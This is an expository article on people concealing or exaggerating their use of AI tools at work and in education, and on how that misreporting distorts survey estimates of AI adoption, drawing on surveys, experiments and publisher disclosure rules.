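# Concealed AI use and the measurement of AI adoption and impact

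## What concealed AI use is and how it enters the statistics

Concealed AI use is any use of artificial intelligence that a person keeps from someone who would want to know, such as a manager, a teacher, an editor or a survey researcher. The tool is most often a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Concealment affects measurement because most figures on AI adoption come from asking people whether they use it. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), a study of students, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago note that these self-reported estimates differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting.

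An employee at an insurance company drafts letters with a chatbot every day but has not told any manager, and she answers "no" when a survey asks whether she uses AI at work. The survey's published adoption rate is then slightly too low. Economists who use the same answers to compare AI users with non-users will count her as a non-user. The time she saves will make non-users look faster than they are, so the measured benefit of AI shrinks towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If a statistical office asks whether the company uses AI, the manager who fills in the form can also answer "no" in good faith. If the employee feels bolder next year and answers "yes", the statistics will show a new AI user even though the way she works has not changed.

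### Permission, disclosure and denial

The employee has kept her AI use from her boss and denied it in an anonymous survey, and she may also have broken a company rule. News reports often group all three as "hidden" or "shadow" AI, but a person can do any one of them without the others.

Whether AI use is unauthorised depends on the rules in place, which are sometimes clear. Gloucestershire Police, in England, dismissed a member of staff for using AI against the force's rules and getting round blocked sites with personal accounts, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). In many workplaces, the rules are less clear. When the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed employees around the world for *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), almost one in five did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, and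 56% said they had used AI tools at work without knowing if this was allowed. A survey question about use alone also does not establish whether that use was permitted. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sensitive item in their survey was about ever having used an AI tool to help complete a study there. They note that this wording covers AI help of any kind, including help that broke no instructions.

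Disclosure concerns a particular audience, and people often don't disclose things that nobody has forbidden. In a 2026 survey of 25,000 UK workers by the consultancy Deloitte, almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that 31% in the same survey were using generative AI without their employer's knowledge. Press accounts leave it unclear whether the 31% refers to all workers or only to the 63% who have used AI for work. If it refers to all workers, about half of users haven't told their employer. If it refers to users, those who haven't told their employer make up about 20% of the workforce (0.31 × 0.63). On either reading, using AI without the employer's knowledge is at least twice as common as using a tool the employer objects to.

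All of those workers, however, told Deloitte about their AI use. Similarly, 57% of employees admitted in a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey that they had passed off AI output as their own or avoided revealing that they had used AI. Among employees who reported an outright ban on generative AI, 67% admitted to conduct such as uploading company information to public tools. People who hide AI use from a boss may still report it in an anonymous survey, so a high rate of workplace secrecy doesn't justify raising a published adoption rate. But the researchers warn that even their anonymous figures may be too low because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to others or to oneself.

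Showing that people deny AI use to researchers requires comparing their direct answers with another measure. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) did this with Vietnamese undergraduates, using a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without the researcher learning which of them did. They found that students concealed cheating with AI when asked about it directly. Students have more reason to hide cheating than office workers have to hide using a chatbot, so it is uncertain how far this finding applies to ordinary adoption surveys.

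### What an adoption rate counts

Whether an AI adoption figure is too low depends on what it measures. Suppose an economy has ten firms and 1,000 workers. One firm employs 910 people and the other nine employ ten each. Only the large firm has adopted AI, and 400 of its staff use it; nobody else does. Three different adoption rates are then correct: 10% of firms have adopted AI, 40% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that has adopted it.

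The United States looked similar at the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, brings together three surveys. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. Firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of US firms but provide 56% of the jobs, and they adopt AI at the highest rate. The share of firms that have adopted AI is easily confused with the share of the labour force working at those firms. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written by Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, gives the same 78% as a share of firms, in a comparison where the lowest estimate for 2025 is 9%.

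Concealed use also affects each count differently. Suppose one worker in one of the nine small firms secretly starts using a chatbot. The true share of workers who use AI rises from 40% to 40.1%. But if a firm counts as an adopter as soon as anyone in it uses AI, the true share of firms that are adopters doubles, from 10% to 20%. Whether the firm should count depends on how adoption is defined. Allen notes that the Census Bureau designed its business survey to pick up significant use, and one worker using a chatbot may not qualify.

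Frequency makes as much difference as the unit. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 73% of employees used AI intentionally at work at least a few times a year, 31% did so weekly or daily, and 17% daily. Allen's figure of 41% for US workers also covers any use, and only 12% had used generative AI daily in the previous week. Counting people gives the same weight to someone who has a chatbot check one email a month as to someone who does half their job with one. Researchers can also count tasks. Goldschlag cites an analysis of chats with Anthropic's AI models which found that 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks.

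### From the true share to the reported share

With the definition fixed, four quantities connect what people do with what a survey researcher publishes:

- *p*, the true share: the share of the population that uses AI under the stated definition.
- *r*, the reported share: the share that says it uses AI when asked.
- *s*, the reporting rate: the share of actual users who say that they use AI.
- *f*, the false-claim rate: the share of non-users who say that they use AI.

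Anyone who answers "yes" is either a user who says so or a non-user who claims to be one. Users are a share *p* of the population, and a fraction *s* of them answer "yes", which contributes *p·s*. Non-users are the remaining 1 − *p*, and a fraction *f* of them answer "yes". Adding the two groups gives

r = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose that half of 1,000 employees use AI (*p* = 50%), that four in five users say so (*s* = 80%), and that 2% of non-users claim to use it (*f* = 2%). Of the 500 users, 400 answer "yes", and so do 10 of the 500 non-users. That makes 410 "yes" answers, so *r* = 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 41%, nine percentage points below the true rate. About one in six of the "no" answers is wrong (100 of 590), compared with about one in 40 of the "yes" answers (10 of 410).

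It makes sense to allow for false claims because some people have reason to appear more familiar with AI than they are. In a 2026 survey of 2,037 working US adults for the software vendor WalkMe, reported by Fortune (2026), 28.3% admitted pretending to know AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. Pretending in a meeting is different from answering a survey falsely, so this figure is not an estimate of *f*, but it makes an *f* of exactly zero hard to believe.

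The two errors bias the reported share in opposite directions, and which is larger depends on how common AI use is. If *s* stays at 80% and *f* at 2%, but only 5% of the 1,000 employees use AI, then 40 of the 50 users and 19 of the 950 non-users answer "yes". The reported share is 5.9%, which is higher than the true share. At these rates, the errors cancel when about 9% of people use AI. When fewer do, a survey overstates adoption even though a fifth of users deny using AI.

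The rates *s* and *f* can also change over time. Allen suggests that social desirability bias has probably changed direction. Soon after generative AI became popular, firms and employees may have been reluctant to report using it because companies were worried about security, whereas senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. If *s* in the first example rose from 80% to 90% while nobody's behaviour changed, *r* would rise from 41% to 46%, and AI use would appear to have grown. Researchers cannot detect misreporting from *r* alone, because *r* would also be 41% if 41% of people used AI and everyone told the truth. Estimating *p* from *r* requires outside evidence on *s* and *f*.

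### Errors that are not hiding

The share 1 − *s* includes every user who fails to say "yes" for any reason, so it should not be read as the share of users who lie. Similarly, a non-user who misreads the question can raise *f* without meaning to impress anyone.

Some people misjudge their own habits. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what 52 people said they used chatbots for with the chat histories they then donated. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. They had little to gain from a false answer because they were about to hand over the records, and the paper suggests that they may not have realised how often they asked chatbots for judgements on subjective, personal matters. These errors concern kinds of use, and someone who misremembers what they ask a chatbot may still remember that they use one.

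Others do not know that they are using AI because, as Goldschlag notes, it can sit inside specialised software with no sign that it is there. Partly for this reason, the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked only about *intentional* use and told respondents to exclude things like email filters. The gap also appears in *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which compares surveys of workers with surveys of firms in European countries in 2024. In Slovenia, firms reported about as much AI as firms in Germany and Austria, but workers reported roughly half as much generative AI use as workers in those two countries. In some parts of the data, firms reported a lot of AI and workers little, which the paper attributes to systems running in the background. In a smaller number, workers reported a lot and firms little, as one would expect where employees have taken up chatbots on their own initiative.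 Some people who answer for firms do not know either. In late 2025, about 10 to 11% of respondents to the Census Bureau's business survey said they did not know whether their firm used AI.

Unclear survey questions also cause errors. A technical definition of AI may confuse respondents, a vague one may cover too much, and people's understanding of "AI" changes with the technology. The way people answer surveys can cause further errors that are unrelated to shame about AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists known problems that include agreeing with whatever a question proposes and giving the first acceptable answer.

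Finally, the people who answer may differ from the people the figure is meant to describe. The Census Bureau's business survey has response rates of only about 10 to 15%, according to Goldschlag. The formula covers only respondents, so it omits this error, which can outweigh the effect of hiding. If half of all employees use AI, as in the earlier example, and users are twice as likely as non-users to fill in the questionnaire, then two thirds of the respondents are users. With *s* still at 80% and *f* at 2%, the reported share is 54%, which is above the true 50% even though a fifth of the users who responded denied using AI.

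Allen attributes most of the difference between the US surveys to whom they sample and what they count, and thinks unauthorised use is no longer a major cause. That seems right as an explanation of why the surveys disagree. It does not settle whether the workers' figure is too low, because executives' reports of high adoption cannot show how many workers used AI but answered "no".

### Who relies on the figures

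The Census Bureau publishes figures on AI use by businesses every two weeks, and the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, has asked the main US statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market. Central banks want adoption rates so they can judge how AI affects productivity and employment, and whether the heavy investment in it can last. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs its own survey of executives.

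Employers need to know which AI tools their staff use to buy licences, plan training and protect confidential data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned security teams not to assume they can see all of this use. Universities have a similar need to know about their students' use. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, observes that administrators without reliable figures risk basing their policies on assumptions.

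Forecasters extrapolate from the survey series. At the start of 2025, around 9% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June the reported adoption rate was in line with that. The forecast may have been accurate, but the match doesn't establish that, because both figures came from the firms' own answers. A manager who was unaware of staff chatbot use in both January and June would have left it out of both answers, which would have helped the figures agree.

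## Why workers hide or exaggerate their AI use

Workers who hide their AI use often expect others to think less of them for it, and experiments suggest that they are right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 people, on whether people expect to be judged for using AI and whether others do judge them. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool for a task at work, and predicted what managers and colleagues would think of them. Those who imagined using AI expected to be seen as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

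### How people judge AI users

Reif and colleagues then asked 1,215 people to rate employees from short descriptions. Some employees had help from AI, some had help from another source, and some had none. The participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other employees.

Giving a fictional person a low rating has no consequences for the rater, so the next experiment involved money. In it, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. They were told that their pay would depend on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose the candidate who never used it, while managers who frequently used it leaned towards the daily user. In the last experiment, which compared tasks, people thought AI users a worse fit for manual work such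 as writing notes by hand, but a slightly better fit for sending personalised emails.

All of these participants were judging strangers. Reif told Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that the effect could be weaker when the evaluator already knows the employee, for instance as a hard worker.

In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona describe 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the drop. But trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. Workers therefore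 have a reason to hide their AI use unless they expect to be caught, in which case disclosing it would lose them less trust.

In a follow-up study in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a dismissal notice that the managing director had sent to a colleague. Some also saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Those who did considered the director less committed and less authentic, and the director's way of working less typical. These impressions accounted for their loss of trust. People may expect more personal effort in a dismissal notice than in a spreadsheet, so the result may not apply to routine work.

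Disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that news readers' trust fell when an article carried a detailed account of how AI had contributed, but not when it carried a one-line notice.

In a more recent experiment, from spring 2026, the workplace software company Atlassian showed 961 US knowledge workers the same email from the same imaginary colleague, with a short note on how the colleague had done the work. When the note mentioned AI, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the colleague "10x lazier", but that ratio is hard to interpret without the starting level, since it could mean a rise from 2% to 20% or from 5% to 50%. Atlassian has a commercial interest in workplaces that embrace AI, so its advice to celebrate AI use calls for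 more caution than its finding of a penalty, which agrees with the academic experiments.

Atlassian also surveyed 1,006 knowledge workers, and nearly 80% said they were entirely open about their AI use with managers and peers. A large penalty for disclosure and widespread openness can coexist if the people who disclose their use mostly work where the penalty is small. But the 80% is self-reported, and the survey would not count anyone who hid their AI use from it as hiding it.

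### Lower pay

Admitting to AI use can also lower a worker's pay. In *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues asked 303 people to imagine running a small business and hiring a graphic designer to make an advertisement, a job they had previously paid $40 to $60 for. In every version, the designer expected to need about an hour. Participants offered $47 on average when AI wasn't mentioned, and $33 when the designer had asked to use it and they had agreed. The 30% drop equals 1.23 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of experiment.

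Participants gave smaller bonuses to designers who had used AI, whether they were freelancers or permanent staff. A freelancer who had used AI got $15, compared with $27 for one whose AI use the story did not mention, and the figures for salaried designers were $16 and $31. The gap was no smaller after a four-year working relationship. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all 11 of their studies, two of which involved real gig workers and real payments. People paid less because they thought an AI user deserved less credit, but this had less effect on pay where a contract made a cut harder to justify. Freelancers, who often agree a new price for each job, therefore have an especially strong reason to hide their AI use. The dollar amounts probably overstate the pay cuts in a real market, because a client who offers $33 for a $47 job may lose the designer.

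Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, measured how much of their own money people would give up to punish AI users. One group of participants counted emojis in five picture grids, and most of them could look up an AI system's answer, which was always correct. A perfect score earned a £1 bonus. The researchers then gave 491 people in the UK 40 pence each and let them spend it on destroying those bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed five pence. The spenders gained nothing, but on average they destroyed about 10% of the bonus of someone who had no access to AI, and 36% of the bonus of someone who had used it on all five grids.

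For some decisions, the 491 participants saw a true record of how often the worker had used AI, and for others they saw only the worker's own report. They destroyed 9.7% of the bonus when the record showed no AI use and 11.5% when the worker merely reported none, so they seem to have doubted some of the denials. But a worker who had used AI on every grid would still have lost less by denying it (about 12 pence) than by admitting it (about 32 pence). The workers in this experiment had to report something, whereas most employees can avoid mentioning AI at all, which probably arouses less suspicion.

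### When fear of being judged reduces AI use

In the experiments so far, people judged AI use that had already happened. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether expecting to be judged changes how much people use AI. In July 2025, he hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to label images. The workers regularly did this kind of work.

Each worker labelled 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. After the worker chose a label, an AI system recommended one. If the two differed, the worker could keep the original answer or switch. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned $10, and 30% of them would be invited back at double the rate, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist.

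Almog told a randomly chosen third of the workers that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. He told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to predict accuracy on the same task with the same AI help, so in principle the specialist had no reason to mark anyone down for using it.

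| | AI reliance private | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed with the worker | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer 14% less often than workers whose reliance was private, and their final accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but the small difference in first-answer accuracy could easily be chance. They were also no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In a simulation, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by workers with private reliance, and their gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of workers with visible reliance.

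Almog explains this with a simple model. Let *c* be a worker's confidence in their first answer and *k* the probability that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever *c* is below *k*. If the worker expects to lose *λ* points of accuracy, in the evaluator's eyes, for each point of reliance on AI, the rule becomes

switch if *c* < *k* − *λ*

Almog estimated the penalty for relying on AI by having rehired workers score each other's records, with their pay depending on picking people who would be accurate. They added about one point to a score for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 for each percentage point of AI reliance. If a worker expects that penalty (*λ* = 0.36) and the AI is right 85% of the time, the confidence level below which the worker switches to the AI's answer falls from 85% to 49%. The worker would keep an answer they were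 only 60% sure of, even though the AI's answer would probably be right.

The workers seem to have worried most about looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose one compliment to stress in their public feedback on Upwork. When he told them that the feedback would also show whether they had used more AI than average, the share who chose "confidence in your own judgment" rose from 11.9% to 25.8%. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track records did not change how much they used the AI.

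This result complicates any correction for hidden AI use. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 employees would use AI if nobody minded, and that stigma affects 100 of them. If those 100 stop using AI and everyone answers a survey honestly, 40% will report using AI, which is the true share. If the 100 keep using AI but deny it, 40% will still report using it, but the true share will be 50%. Dividing the reported share by 80%, the proportion of users who admit to using AI, gives the correct figure in the second case, but in the first it would count 100 people who don't use AI as users. Almog measured how often people relied on AI, not whether they used it at all, so his 14% doesn't estimate the size of either group.

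Almog's workers could not hide their reliance on AI, but some people do when they can. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* describes three studies in which 1,678 people applied for a small job. Requiring applicants to disclose AI use sharply reduced visible use, but it also led some to use AI in ways that avoided detection. Human resources professionals who did not know about the AI use rated those applicants' work highest. When more applicants knew that AI improved the work but attracted disapproval, nearly twice as many chose to use it covertly. If visible AI use falls after a company introduces a disclosure rule, the fall is therefore likely to be partly a real reduction and partly concealment, and the visible figure alone does not show how much is due to each.

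### Rules, confidential data and job security

Some workers worry more about breaking a rule than about looking lazy. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* covers a survey in which two thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools. Of those caught breaking AI policies, 48% faced formal disciplinary action. More than a third of respondents had entered customer information into public AI systems, and these workers may deny both sharing the data and using a chatbot.

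The rate was much lower than two thirds in Deloitte's UK survey, where almost one in ten respondents had used a banned or disapproved tool. The surveys asked different people and worded the question differently, and a gap that wide is a reason not to treat two thirds as typical or apply either figure to another workforce. The 57% from the University of Melbourne and KPMG also needs care, because it combines concealment, such as hiding AI use from a manager, with what may be normal office practice, such as pasting a chatbot's paragraph into a report without comment.

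Much of the AI use that employers don't see started without any decision to hide it. For *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany between July and December 2024, independently of their employers. They found that 64% used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of those users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool. Roughly 43% of all employees therefore relied mainly on a tool their employer had not introduced. In German surveys of firms, by contrast, adoption is typically between about 10% and 27%.

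The German survey asked who had introduced the tool, not whether the boss knew about it, so the 43% is not a rate of concealment. Many managers presumably know that their staff use ChatGPT and don't mind. The informal users also used AI less often. About 23% of them used it often or always, compared with 45% of people whose employer had provided the tool. Informal users make up two thirds of AI users but only about half of the frequent ones, so a survey that missed all of them would understate the number of users more than the amount of regular use.

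Fortune (2025) reported a similar gap in the United States. Research by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI chatbots or similar tools, while at more than 90% of companies at least some employees regularly used personal ones for work.

Fear of replacement gives workers another reason to hide AI use. An employee who points out that a chatbot can do most of a task may be arguing for cutting their own job. In the first experiment by Reif and colleagues, people expected that using AI would make them look more replaceable. But this fear isn't needed to explain why people hold back. Almog fixed the number of second jobs in advance so that workers would not think using the AI could reduce the supply of work, and they still used it less when the evaluator could see.

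Employees may also keep quiet about using AI because they expect managers to fill any time saved with more work. None of these experiments tests that motive directly, but Atlassian's comes close. When the imaginary colleague said AI had "saved me time", 43% of participants would have recommended them for the project, compared with 51% when the colleague said AI had helped support the team and client. Employees who notice this have a reason to admit using AI but understate the time it saves. A survey could then count AI users correctly and still underestimate the benefit.

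### Who penalises AI use

How evaluators judge AI use depends partly on whether they use AI themselves, although experiments disagree on how much. In the hiring experiment by Reif and colleagues, evaluators who frequently used AI preferred candidates who did too. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, participants punished workers more the more those workers used AI, but the increase was smaller among participants who regularly used AI themselves. Schilke and Reimann found that even frequent AI users lost trust in someone who disclosed using it, and that a favourable attitude to technology weakened the effect without removing it. The results may differ partly because the experiments measured different things. A hiring manager who thinks that AI improves performance has a reason to choose the AI user, even while trusting that person a little less.

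Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026 and found that AI use rises with seniority. If people who use AI judge its use more gently, then senior leaders may, on average, be a more sympathetic audience than colleagues. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* also links working with AI to receiving less help from coworkers.

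Most of the studies found that the penalty does not depend on the AI user's sex. Reif and colleagues varied the age, sex and occupation of the employees across 384 descriptions, and none of these changed the result. Almog's workers cut back on AI to a similar extent whatever their sex, ethnicity, education or experience on the platform. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people who saw advertisements for family doctors rated those who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, largely regardless of the doctor's own characteristics. However, in an experiment that Acar and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, software engineers reviewing identical code gave a colleague who had used AI a lower competence rating, by 13% if the colleague was a woman and by 6% if he was a man. Men and women may therefore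 not have equal reason to hide AI use in every profession.

It is unclear whether the penalty is fading. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that using AI will reveal less about a person as it becomes standard practice, and Makridis found that the share of employees who use it frequently grew from under 10% to over 27%. But Atlassian still found a large penalty in spring 2026, and younger people reacted more strongly in the study of family doctors, which doesn't suggest that the stigma will disappear with a new generation. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, say they don't know whether the effect will last. Comparing experiments from different years can't settle this because they used different tasks and participants. Someone would have to repeat the same experiment with similar people.

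### Reasons to exaggerate

In some workplaces, people who don't use AI have to explain themselves. Atlassian asked participants to describe their team's attitude to AI. Among those whose company actively celebrated it, the laziness penalty almost disappeared, and participants rated the colleague who disclosed AI use as more efficient than the one who didn't. Atlassian did not assign people to these workplaces at random, so people who already liked AI may have been more likely to work there. Either way, claiming to use AI is safer for an employee whose audience approves of it.

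Some employers judge staff partly on whether they use AI, which gives employees who barely use it a reason to exaggerate. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that using AI was now a "baseline expectation" and that the company would add questions about it to performance reviews. Job seekers can have the same incentive. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis of Indian job advertisements in which positions that required AI offered higher wages.

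Usage targets and leaderboards that rank staff by their AI use can also change what people do. An employee who runs pointless prompts to move up a ranking can truthfully say in a survey that they use AI, but their usage log makes it look as if the tool does more useful work than it does. An employee who never opens the tool but claims to rely on it raises the false-claim rate. Some workers told WalkMe that they had bluffed about AI in meetings, which suggests that some people would make such claims under pressure.

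The combined effect on a survey can be large. In the earlier example, half of the employees used AI and the reported share was 41%. Suppose that management then announces that it expects everyone to use AI. Actual use stays the same, but the reporting rate among users rises from 80% to 95% and the false-claim rate among non-users rises from 2% to 10%. The reported share becomes 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 52.5%. Reported adoption would grow by more than a quarter, and the survey would go from understating AI use to overstating it.

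### The likely direction of misreporting

Many of these motives weaken when the person asking has no power over the respondent. An anonymous survey by an outside researcher removes most of the risk of discipline or lower pay, but it may not remove embarrassment. Almog reports that in a companion experiment people held back from using AI in front of others even when no money depended on it. The table gives the most likely direction of error in each setting. These directions are inferred from the experiments and surveys above, not measured.

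| Setting | Main motive | Likely direction of misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's own survey, where AI is banned or the rules are unclear | Fear of discipline, or of revealing a data leak | Use understated |
| Anonymous survey by an outside researcher | Wish not to seem lazy or unsure of oneself | Use somewhat understated |
| Freelancer reporting to a client | Fear of lower pay | Use understated |
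| Job applicant, evaluator who does not use AI | Fear of rejection | Use understated |
| Job applicant, evaluator who often uses AI | Wish to seem capable | Use overstated |
| Workplace that celebrates AI or includes it in performance reviews | Wish to meet expectations | Use overstated |
| Question about hours saved | Fear of extra work or of losing the job | Savings understated, even by people who admit using AI |
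| Work where an evaluator can see each use of AI | Wish to seem confident in one's own judgement | Little misreporting, because people use less AI instead |

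## Why students and researchers hide their AI use

Teachers assign essays and problem sets to find out what students can do themselves, so a student who admits to using AI may be admitting that the work shows less of their own ability than it appears to. Researchers who disclose AI use when they submit a paper take a similar risk. Rules also differ between courses and between journals, so students and researchers often can't tell whether disclosing AI use would mean admitting they broke one.

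### Course rules and penalties

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone’s using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it*, interviewed 23 students at a large public university in the United States. One student had a class that allowed AI for research, another class that banned it and a third that required students to credit it. Asking a chatbot to summarise an article can therefore be allowed in one class and against the rules in another. Some teachers are unsure of the rules too. A doctoral student who taught a class did not know the policy and had copied the AI rules in the syllabus from another course. The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026) covers a survey in which most students took tests without knowing whether AI was allowed.

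Students may avoid asking whether AI is allowed because the question could suggest that they already use it. *What Your Students Aren't Telling You About AI* (Söken, 2026) describes research at the University of Oregon that included interviews with ten students, only one of whom felt comfortable asking an instructor to clarify the AI policy. Another student said that people kept quiet in case the teacher told them it was cheating, and used AI anyway. A third said the instructor's view made no difference, and used AI for busywork but not for assignments that seemed meaningful. Clearer rules might persuade the second student to be open, but probably not the third.

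Students who guess wrong about what is allowed risk being punished for misconduct, with penalties ranging from a lower mark to expulsion. One student told Fu and colleagues that a professor had reported half of a class for using AI. Another had checked the syllabus but misread it, and withdrew from the course after learning that the instructor had sent students who used AI to academic review. This student had not plagiarised, and before learning of the reviews could have told a survey in good faith that they had broken no rules.

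Students who don't use AI can also be accused of using it. One interviewee had a friend whose teammates on a group project wrongly accused her of using AI because her bullet points resembled a chatbot's. They wanted her to rework the whole document, although they were using AI themselves. A student who fears such an accusation has a reason to deny even permitted use, since admitting to using AI to check grammar could make it harder to convince a teacher that AI did not write the essay.

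### Shame and the influence of friends

The students Fu and colleagues interviewed described a widespread "AI shame". One had watched classmates dim their screens to the minimum whenever they switched to ChatGPT. Another discussed using AI only with close friends, for fear of being known as a weaker worker. An engineering student in the UK told Wonkhe, a higher education news site, that others might keep quiet because using AI could look like cheating or like failing to understand the assignment. A teacher's permission would remove the worry about cheating, but students could still fear seeming not to understand the work.

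Friends often influenced students more than official rules did. Several students started using AI because people around them were getting good results with it, even where professors disapproved. One said you have to assume everybody uses it, so anyone who follows a ban is at a disadvantage. But friends can also discourage AI use. A hockey player said teammates used AI very carefully or not at all, because getting caught would hurt the team.

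All the interviewees had used generative AI and had volunteered, so the study helps explain why students hide AI use but not how many do. Shame can also reduce AI use itself. According to research cited in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), students who feel more guilt about AI are less willing to use it for creative tasks and to report using it. As with Almog's freelancers, a low share of students reporting AI use may therefore partly reflect a low share who actually use it.

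### Would students obey a ban?

*Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports on the largest UK survey on this question, led from Edinburgh Napier University and covering more than 6,000 students at seven universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it for part or all of an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden. The researchers concluded that most students who use AI are honest most of the time.

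Social desirability bias may have inflated the share of student users who said they would obey a ban (67%), because only that answer makes a student look honest. The question is also partly hypothetical, so students can sincerely overestimate how well they would resist temptation the night before a deadline. The true share could be 67%, but the survey would give the same result if only half of users would obey and about a third of the rest said they would (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.34 = 0.67). The answers alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

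The 67% figure covers only students who said they used AI, so it would leave out anyone who hid all their use. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said they did not use AI for their studies. Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* found that 94% of 1,054 UK undergraduates used generative AI to support assessed work. Concealment could explain some of this gap, but so could differences in who answered and how the surveys defined use. Many of the 32% may also be telling the truth, because more than half of the students in that larger survey said that ethical and environmental concerns discouraged them from using AI.

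Even the rate of rule-breaking that students admit to is uncertain. In *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…*, an early account of the same project, Gow and Illingworth (2026) reported that more than 10% of students used AI for all or most assessments even if told not to, and that a further 20% sometimes did. The first figure is about twice the later 5.2%, possibly because the two cover different groups or versions of the data. Since students have little reason to falsely admit to breaking the rules, either figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

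The same bias can affect the reasons students give. In Wonkhe's survey, they ranked ethics and the value of learning far above the risk of detection as influences on how they use AI. Those answers may be sincere, but few people like to say that they behave well only because they might get caught. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, found that US students reported much more misuse by their peers than by themselves. They could be understating their own misuse, exaggerating other people's, or both.

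### What journals and conferences require

Most large publishers let authors use AI to write papers but require them to declare it, while some conferences set tighter limits for peer reviewers. The table draws on Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, Elsevier's *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content*, and Enago's *Elsevier AI Guidelines*, which summarizes Elsevier's journal rules as of April 2026, before their August update. The information on the computing societies ACM, AAAI and IEEE comes from *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026). The last three rows give the rules of ICLR and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences.

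| Publisher, society or conference | Who | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Authors | Declare generative AI use, including copy editing; describe research uses in the methods section |
| Elsevier journals (April 2026) | Authors | Declare AI help with writing, except basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation |
| Elsevier books | Authors | Declare the tool, its purpose and the extent of the author's oversight |
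| ACM | Authors | Fully disclose AI-generated content; if in doubt, disclose |
| AAAI and IEEE | Authors | Disclose any generative AI use |
| ICLR 2026 | Authors and reviewers | Disclose any use of a language model; organisers reject papers with extensive undisclosed use |
| ICML 2026, Policy A | Reviewers | No language models, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers |
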